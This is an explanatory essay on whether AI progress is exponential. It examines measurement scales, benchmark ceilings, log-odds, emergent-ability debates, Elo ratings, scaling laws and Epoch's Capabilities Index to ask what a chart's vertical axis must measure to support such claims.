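# Is AI progress exponential, and what should be measured to tell?

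## What a claim of exponential progress needs from its vertical axis

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal period, so a quantity that doubles this year doubles again next year. Many researchers and company leaders hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving this way. Others think it improves steadily, or has begun to slow. Both sides tend to argue from charts with time on the horizontal axis and some measure of AI models on the vertical axis. These measures include test scores, win rates against rival models, the length of task a model can finish, the computing power used to train it, and the money customers pay for it.

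Two well-known charts of AI progress cover much the same models but look very different. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI scores have climbed in a nearly straight line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein says that an exponential function fits the growth in time horizons very well over roughly five years. A new frontier model (one among the most capable at its release) is another step of about the usual size on Epoch's chart, whereas each doubling on METR's adds as much as all the progress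 before it.

Both charts can be correct, since a bank balance can grow exponentially while its number of digits grows linearly. But saying that AI itself, or its "capability", grows exponentially leaves out which quantity was measured. That claim needs a vertical axis on which "twice as capable" has a meaning.

### Four shapes of growth

Four curves recur in the dispute. In the formulas, t is time and y is the quantity on the vertical axis.

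| Shape | Formula | Time y takes to double | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Lengthens as y grows | Bends towards flat |
| Exponential | y = A · 2^(t/d) | Always d | Straight line |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Nearly constant at first, then longer; no doubling once y passes L/2 | Nearly straight, then flat |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (T − t) | (T − t)/2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last | Bends upward |

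The logistic, or S-shaped, curve has a ceiling, L, and is steepest at its inflection point, the date m, when y is half of L. Long before m it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so people still disagree about which curve fits a short record. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at the finite date T. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before T. Even a small change in what the axis measures can move a trend from one row of the table to another. The forum thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, for example, includes a claim that METR's own measure probably grows exponentially while a human-relative version of it probably grows hyperbolically.

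People have poor intuition for exponential growth. In a worked example in Inference, a science review, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 101 after ten steps if it grows by ten at each step, but 1,024 if it doubles each time. According to Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive*, something that grows by x per cent a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks.

A logarithmic axis makes such growth easier to read because it gives equal height to equal factors, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log₂ y = log₂ A + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains that the straight line in METR's chart corresponds to a constant doubling time, which METR put at about seven months, or as little as three if one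 counts only models after 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and by a factor of a thousand in just under six years.

### What the numbers allow

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Its test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped invent. His influential reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve all the information they record.

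An ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, records only order. Any relabelling that keeps the order (a monotonic transformation) serves just as well as the original. An ordinal scale is enough to support the claim that model B is better than model A.

On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another (x′ = ax + b), so equal differences in temperature stay equal. The claim that progress is speeding up means that this year's gain is larger than last year's. Those gains are differences, so comparing them requires at least an interval scale.

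A ratio scale adds a true zero, meaning none of the thing being measured, and allows only a change of unit (x′ = ax), such as from inches to feet. Lengths, counts and temperatures in kelvins are on ratio scales. The claim "capability doubles every year" needs a ratio scale too. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual illustration that 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. Stevens added that one may properly take logarithms only on ratio scales, which matters for every chart with a logarithmic axis. A logarithm turns ratios into distances, so the ratios must be meaningful to begin with.

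Statisticians have long criticized this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* argues that people who use it ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of newer work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists who average ordinal scores, against the rules, often get fruitful results. These objections mostly concern which calculations an analyst may perform, and the underlying principle is harder to dispute. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states it as a restriction to statistics that stay the same when one legitimate numbering replaces another. If "doubled" is true under one numbering and false under an equally good one, it describes the numbering rather than the thing being measured.

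### How to straighten any rising curve

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 8 and 64 on some measure. The score grows eightfold each year, doubling every four months. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the models score 0, 3 and 6, a steady gain of three points a year. Both scales put the models in the same order, so if the original scores are meaningful only as a ranking, the data give no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

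Any strictly rising series, however uneven, can be relabelled to be linear or exponential without changing the order of its values. For example, a measure might give 1, 2, 50 and 51 in four successive years. Replacing each value with the number of its year gives 1, 2, 3, 4, which is exactly linear. Replacing each value with 2 raised to that number gives 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exactly exponential. An ordinal scale records only order, so the claim that progress on it is exponential or linear has no content.

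An interval scale rules out most of these relabellings, but still allows adding a constant. Adding 10 to the exponential series 1, 8, 64 gives 11, 18, 74, and the yearly growth factors change from 8 and 8 to about 1.6 and 4.1. The points now curve upward on a logarithmic axis, and an incautious reader would report growth faster than exponential. The same problem arises with real units. If a pan of water warms from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 degrees Celsius in successive minutes, its Celsius reading doubles every minute. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68, 104 and 176, which grow by factors of 1.36, 1.53 and 1.69.

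Adding a constant does not change the ratio between gains. The gains in the invented series are 7 and then 56, with or without the added 10, so the second gain is always eight times the first. Someone with a genuine interval scale therefore cannot make the popular claim that "capability doubles", but can make the weaker, still dramatic claim that the yearly gains grow exponentially.

Trend lines can still be useful for forecasting, despite the relabelling argument. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, one of the people behind METR's time-horizon work, says he thinks most believers in regular AI progress began as sceptics, made their own guesses about the future, and noticed that the lines had predicted it better. A relabelling made to fit past values doesn't predict the next one. But a rule fixed in advance, such as "plot the logarithm of task length", can fail with the next model, so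 each time it holds there is some reason to trust its forecasts of task length. Those successes don't show whether the logarithm or the raw number of minutes is the better measure of capability, since both give the same forecast.

### From the reading to what people care about

Some AI measures, such as the number of tasks solved on a coding test, are counts with a true zero, so forty solved tasks are twice as many as twenty. But as a measure of the ability behind those solutions, the same score is only ordinal, so it can rank models but can't show that one is twice as able as another. Stevens's later table of examples, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, can therefore list counts under ratio scales and raw scores under ordinal ones without contradiction.

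Getting from a number on a chart to the thing people argue about takes two inferences. The first goes from a result, such as "solved 40 of these tasks", to skill at programming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between an instrument's reading and a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, and stresses that inferring the outcome from the reading requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings. The second inference goes from skill at programming to what people care about, perhaps whether a company can ship software with half the staff, or whether an attacker can break into a hospital's network.

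If more of one thing reliably goes with more of the next, both steps preserve order. They need not preserve spacing, so equal gains in score can differ greatly in value. For a system that controls a lift's brakes, the improvement from 99 to 99.99 per cent reliability may be the only one that matters, with all lower levels equally useless. For a system that proposes new antibiotics, going from no successes to one in a hundred may be worth more than all later gains.

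Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, argued for the exponential view in his September 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he answered claims of stagnation with data from several evaluations that he reads as showing continued exponential improvement. He compared the doubters to the politicians and journalists who failed to recognize the coming COVID-19 pandemic long after the trend had made its scale obvious.

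He has a point that people judge a fast-growing thing by its present size, which under exponential growth is always small compared with what comes next. But the virus is a more favourable case than AI. Infections can be counted, they multiply for a known reason (each patient infects others), and more infections fill more hospital beds in rough proportion. Minutes of task length can also be counted, so it makes sense to say that METR's time horizon doubles. The claim that AI capabilities double also needs an argument for why they would multiply and another for why their effects would grow in proportion, and the comparison with a virus provides neither.

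### How temperature got its scale

Thermometry once had the same problem and largely solved it, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Makers of early thermometers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly. But thermometers with different liquids gave different readings between those points. According to NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. This left open which liquid expands evenly with heat.

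Chang calls the obstacle the problem of nomic measurement. To measure a quantity X that we can't observe directly, we infer it from an observable quantity Y using a law, X = f(Y). But testing the law requires values of X, which are what we were trying to find. AI has the same problem, where X is capability and Y is a benchmark score.

Jean-André De Luc tried to break the circle in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. Where the calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

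In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could check without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers did not agree. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct.

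Checking whether a thermometer was correct required a theory of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. In his definition, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This gives the scale both equal units and a true zero. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* recounts how experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale in practice. The physicist Ernst Mach did not see this as the discovery of a fact. He argued in 1896 that there is no answer to which fluid expands evenly until people agree on a standard by convention. AI capability could be treated the same way, by choosing an axis because it is useful and no longer asking whether it is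 the true one.

AI measurement seems less developed than thermometry was in Regnault's time. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by a few degrees between accepted fixed points, whereas the ECI and the time horizon produce curves of different shapes. Capability has no agreed fixed points, and nobody has a theory that defines a scale for it as thermodynamics did for temperature.

### Whether there is a quantity at all

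Efforts to measure temperature succeeded partly because temperature turned out to be a quantity. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that psychologists had assumed the same of intelligence, attitudes and other attributes without testing it. To measure something in the physicist's sense is to estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. Such ratios exist only if the attribute has additive structure, meaning that any larger amount consists of a smaller amount plus a definite difference, as a longer length consists of a shorter length plus the remainder. The claim that an attribute has this structure is an empirical hypothesis and may be false, so anyone who wants a quantitative science has to test it before building instruments.

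Michell blamed Stevens for the neglect of the first task. Stevens had defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, which is broad enough that a scoring rule already counts as measurement. Michell checked 44 psychology books that defined the term. He found that 39 used a definition like Stevens's and none used one like the physicist's.

He wanted some evidence that intelligence is a quantity, but it did not have to be as direct as laying two rulers end to end. He accepted that the evidence for treating temperature and density as quantities is entirely indirect.

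Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that such evidence is available. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, rests on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of results. A psychologist who uses it hypothesises that ability is a quantity, then checks the model against data. If ability and difficulty combine by addition, the ordering of results across all pairings of people and questions has to satisfy certain conditions, and real results can violate them. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey had proved in 1964 that this kind of ordering can be enough to construct additive scales. For example, one can construct additive scales for temperature and pressure from the way the volume of a gas changes with them, without a prior scale for volume.

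The reply does seem to answer the charge that the hypothesis can't be tested, but it gives less support to the claim that AI capability doubles. A successful test would show that a scale measures, in equal units, how well something answers questions of a certain kind. That would justify the step from the reading to the thing measured, but not the further step to consequences. Additive structure of this sort also doesn't guarantee a true zero. Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and saw no need to define zero intelligence.

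### Five criteria for a vertical axis

An axis can be good enough for one claim and useless for another, so it helps to judge each candidate on five separate points.

1. Equal units. One unit should stand for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. If it does not, a bend in the curve may come from the ruler, and talk of acceleration or slowdown has nothing to rest on.

2. A true zero. Zero should mean none of the thing. Growth rates, doubling times and straight lines on a logarithmic axis all depend on it.

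3. No ceiling in the range used. A percentage cannot pass 100, so any score of this kind must flatten in the end, whatever the models are doing. A floor causes the opposite trouble: models that all score zero may still differ a good deal.

4. Independence from the models tested. If test designers choose new tasks because those tasks separate the latest models, the ruler changes along with the thing it measures. joelbkr suspects something related in METR's own data. The tasks that carry most of the information about time horizons have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models, so the measured progress may be real and yet cover an ever narrower part of what people do.

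5. A known relation to consequences. One should be able to say what a given rise on the axis does to output, wages or the risk of harm, at least roughly. An axis with perfect units and a true zero can still fail here. Response time is a ratio scale, and a model that gives the same wrong answer in half the time is twice as fast.

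## Test scores, win rates and prediction error

Most charts of AI progress show the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that each model gets right. A percentage can grow exponentially only for a short time, because it cannot exceed 100. A score of 10 per cent that doubles every year reaches 80 per cent after three years and cannot double again.

In 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, described AI as improving exponentially and fitted exponential curves to scores on four benchmarks. A reply on Substack, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, extends those curves. The curve for GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, stood at 87 per cent on 5 March and doubled every 237 days. It would therefore pass 100 per cent around 21 April, and by summer AI would be "beating human experts 110% of the time". On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult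 science questions, the curve had already reached the maximum score, and the eight latest models all scored below it. The reply concludes that a logistic curve fits such scores better, and that the scores are therefore evidence of slowing improvement.

The point about the ceiling is correct, but it undercuts the conclusion about slowing, since the ceiling alone would flatten the scores.

### Floors and ceilings

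A growth rate can be hard to infer from percentage scores, such as those on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of about fifty research-level mathematics problems.

| When | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

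Epoch published GPT-5 Pro's score in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro's in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5's score is second-hand, from a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied (2026). Astra's score comes from its developer, OpenAI, in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

Epoch changed the test during the three months or so in which the score rose from 38 to 88 per cent. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If each of those 19 faults had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored little more than 60 per cent on the original set. Digital Applied reports that Epoch found higher scores across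 the board on the corrected set, with similar rankings. Some of the rise therefore came from repairing the test, but we can't tell from the table how much.

Faulty problems can also create a false plateau. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported 32 runs on FrontierMath of GPT-5, then a current model. The share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 per cent. Pooling every run of every model raised the share to 57 per cent, and Epoch guessed that even unlimited reruns would solve less than 70 per cent. This was a fair estimate of what those models would score, but some of the unsolved problems were probably faulty, so no solver could have got them right.

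Test scores that have long sat near zero may suddenly shoot up, which can falsely suggest that progress has taken off. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent in September was 125 times as high, which implies a doubling time of less than a month, but this is not the growth rate of a general ability to learn games.

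The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between model and game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles by the same organisation, also had more than one "best score" at a time. On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent, for $2.20 a task, and the best competition entry at 24 per cent on a private set of puzzles, for $0.20 a task. The test also has a rather low ceiling. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle, so full marks would show only that a model can do what ordinary people, between them, can do.

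Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Saturation depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the ability of the models. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked AI models to prove or disprove them. Astra scored 3 per cent, although it is at the ceiling of FrontierMath Tier 4.

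### Log-odds and error rates

One remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, ln(p / (1 − p)). Equal steps in log-odds look like this:

| Log-odds | Score | Odds of success | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 12% |
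| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 5% |

Each step multiplies the odds by the same 2.7, although the gains in percentage points shrink from 23 to 15 to 7.

This transformation provides the best reply to the argument that benchmark charts are "really" logistic. Rearranging the formula for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent gives ln(y / (1 − y)) = k(t − m), which is a straight line in t. So if a model's odds of success grow exponentially at a constant rate, its percentage score follows an S-shaped logistic curve. A good logistic fit therefore can't be evidence that the models are slowing. Mollick had conceded in a post on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement.

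The reply replaces "AI is improving exponentially" with a narrower claim, "the odds of answering these questions correctly are growing exponentially", and someone still has to argue that odds are the quantity that matters. It also doesn't address the Substack critic's point about money. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of Mollick's four tests, the top-scoring model cost $8.08 per attempt and the runner-up $5.07, against $1.27 for a lower-scoring rival. If developers get part of each gain by using more computation per question, relabelling the axis won't show how much.

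A popular alternative is to plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale. Going from 90 to 99 per cent correct is then a tenfold gain, as is going from 99 to 99.9, so engineers speak of adding "nines" of reliability. This method nearly agrees with log-odds at high scores, where going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by 11, but differs greatly at low scores. Going from 1 to 10 per cent also multiplies the odds by 11, but only cuts the error rate from 99 to 90 per cent. If a model's log-odds rise steadily from a very low start, its progress on a chart of error rates will look almost flat for a long time and then speed up.

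The right metric depends on what the user needs. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the most she can gain is a 100 per cent success rate. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and has no such limit. They then compare two developers, one whose spending on training grows exponentially and one whose spending stays fixed, while better hardware and methods help both. The gap between the developers eventually shrinks to nothing on any bounded metric, but it keeps widening when measured in nines. A government deciding whether to restrict computing power would therefore draw opposite lessons from the two kinds of metric.

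Neither transformation can recover what the test didn't measure. On a test of 50 problems, 49 correct answers give log-odds of 3.9, and 50 give infinity. Small differences in procedure also have large effects on log-odds near the ceiling. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate, the log-odds of the best result rose by 5.8 between March and September, while switching Astra from one harness to the other added 6.4.

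### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

An earlier dispute about the shape of progress centred on the choice of scoring rule. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent abilities", where small language models scored about zero on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. People concerned with safety worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer takes L steps, each correct with probability p, and one slip spoils the whole, the chance of a correct answer is about p^L. For an answer of 20 steps:

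| Accuracy per step | Wrong steps expected | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls gradually, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then jumps. On a test of a hundred questions, the two weakest models would probably both look incapable.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic problems and four models of the GPT-3 family. When an answer counted only if it was entirely correct, scores jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large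 collection of tasks, over 92 per cent of claimed emergent abilities (those that appear suddenly in larger models) appeared under two of 39 metrics, both of which give no credit for near misses. The researchers also produced jumps in image-recognition networks by counting a result only when the network classified several images in a row correctly. They claimed only that some reported jumps were caused by the choice of metric.

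Later work supports that limited claim but counts against a broader one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than thirty models and compared their test scores with their prediction error during training. On some tests, including the four-option exam questions of MMLU, the models scored no better than guessing until their prediction error fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the team scored models by the probability they gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong.

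Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random numbers that set each run's starting point, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their charts show a jump at whatever size the single run happens to succeed. On this account, the jump reflects a real difference in ability, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

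Forecasting also remains difficult. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability that a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, so predicting the score means predicting all of these probabilities (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once during training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

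Whether a smooth metric is better depends on what it is used for. A company that uses a model to fill in tax returns needs every line to be correct, so the rise from 12 to 82 per cent is a real and sudden improvement for that company. Counting wrong steps is more useful for anticipating that improvement.

### Win rates, ratings and chess engines

Win rates have a ceiling too, but the ratings derived from them need not. In the Bradley–Terry model each player has a strength s, and

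P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds that A wins are then s_A / s_B. Suppose A has strength 3. It beats an opponent of strength 1 three times in four, at odds of 3 to 1, and an opponent of strength 12 one time in five, at odds of 1 to 4. If A's strength doubles to 6, the odds double against both opponents, becoming 6 to 1 and 1 to 2. Zero strength means losing every game, so strength is measured on a ratio scale.

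The Elo rating familiar from chess is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale: R = 400 × log₁₀ s, plus a constant. This gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and doubling the odds takes about 120 points. Like Celsius, the scale has an arbitrary zero, so a program rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. But if a program gains 120 points every two years, its odds of beating any fixed opponent double every two years, and it is fair to call this exponential growth.

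Chess engines come close to this pattern. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Neil Thompson and others showing that the Elo ratings of historical chess and Go programs rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of their computing power. Similar results hold for the smaller games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. This linear relationship means that strength is a power of computing power, s = kC^b, so multiplying the computing power by some factor always multiplies the winning odds by another fixed factor. If computing power grows exponentially, so does strength, while the rating rises linearly. For the same engines, the win rate against the human world champion follows a third curve. It climbed from near zero, and since some time after Garry Kasparov's defeat in 1997 it has been stuck at its ceiling, because even a cheap smartphone can now beat any human.

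Elo separates the strongest engines poorly because they rarely lose to each other and it counts a draw as half a win. If one engine wins a single game in a hundred against another and draws the rest, it scores 50.5 per cent, which puts it only 3.5 points ahead. If we leave out the draws, it has won every game, and its ratio of wins to losses is infinite. Tournament organisers reduce the number of draws by starting engines from positions that favour one side. That separates the engines, but it measures their play in positions they would have avoided in a normal game. And if perfect play leads to a draw, there is a limit to how strong any engine can become.

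Outside games, a more basic problem is that winning odds measure how reliably one competitor beats another, but not by how much. A sprinter who always runs 100 metres in 9.9 seconds has infinite odds of beating one who always takes 10.0, though the difference in speed is only 1 per cent. This hardly matters in chess, where being good mostly means winning games, but it matters a great deal for leaderboards that rank AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A model that wins 10 comparisons for every one it loses may give vastly better answers or slightly but consistently better ones. Most work also has no opponent, and a hospital that wants its records in order gains nothing from knowing that one model's program beat another's. Item response theory in effect treats test questions as the opponents, but it then measures strength only at answering those questions.

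### Prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Developers measure how well they predict with log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Unlike a test score, log-loss falls whenever a prediction gets slightly better.

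It also follows an unusually regular law. As training compute C increases, the loss falls as

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the part that no model can remove, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a well-known 2022 estimate of this law that halving the removable part takes about 90 times as much compute. The exponent α is then about 0.15, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part by 30 per cent. As long as compute grows exponentially, the removable loss falls by the same factor every year.

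The size of a proportional fall in prediction error depends on an estimate of E, the part of the loss that cannot be removed. If E is 1.7, a fall in total loss from 2.1 to 1.9 halves the removable part but reduces the total by only about a tenth. This limits the use of "half the error" as a substitute for "twice the ability", even though prediction error follows a regular law and capability has no comparable scale.

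Even halving the removable part of the loss has no fixed effect on what a model can do. Suppose a task requires 100 correct tokens, errors are independent and E is negligible. The chance of success is then e^(−100L). Halving the loss repeatedly from 0.08 to 0.005 gives success rates of 0.03, 2, 14, 37 and 61 per cent. The first halving multiplies the success rate by more than fifty and the last by less than two. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are a bigger problem, because while the loss was above 2.2, better prediction steadily raised scores on easier tests such as trivia questions but did not raise exam scores.

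Prediction error is still a good guide to which model will score higher. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between prediction error per character and test scores, across 31 models and twelve benchmarks. But one developer's loss figures are hard to compare with another's, because loss depends on the text being predicted and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed equally well when they had the same training text, tokenizer and design.

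## Indexes that combine many tests

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To track progress for longer, its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores below come from three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

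| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

None of the three tests covers the whole range of models. GPT-4's score left little room for improvement on GSM8K, and OTIS Mock AIME could hardly have separated models weaker than GPT-4. To put LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on the same scale, we have to estimate how much harder each test is than the one before, using models that were scored on more than one test.

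### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The team came from Epoch and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

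Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a percentage. Statisticians call a function used this way a link function because it links an unobserved quantity to an observed score.

The slope α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

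Suppose the slope α is 1, and model P scores 88 per cent on a benchmark while model Q scores 27 per cent. Their log-odds are about 2 and −1, so P lies two units above the benchmark's difficulty and Q one unit below it, a gap of three units. If α were 2, the same scores would imply a gap of only 1.5 units.

P scores 27 per cent on a second, harder benchmark, which also has a slope of 1 and which Q never took. The difficulty of this benchmark is therefore one unit above P and three above the first benchmark. A newer model, R, scores 50 per cent on it, which puts R one unit above P and four above Q. Q and R can be compared, although they have no test in common, because P took both benchmarks.

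Real scores never fit together so neatly, so the researchers estimated everything at once. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and they left out any model with fewer than four scores. A program adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Because the program fits everything jointly, a new benchmark can change the estimated capability of a model that nobody has retested.

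The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points.

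The ECI score rose by 66 per cent from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the paper's scale, but by 19 per cent on the public scale. Like the Celsius scale, the ECI therefore has no meaningful growth rate or doubling time, although differences between scores can be compared if the method works.

### The record since GPT-4

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
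| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Set by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

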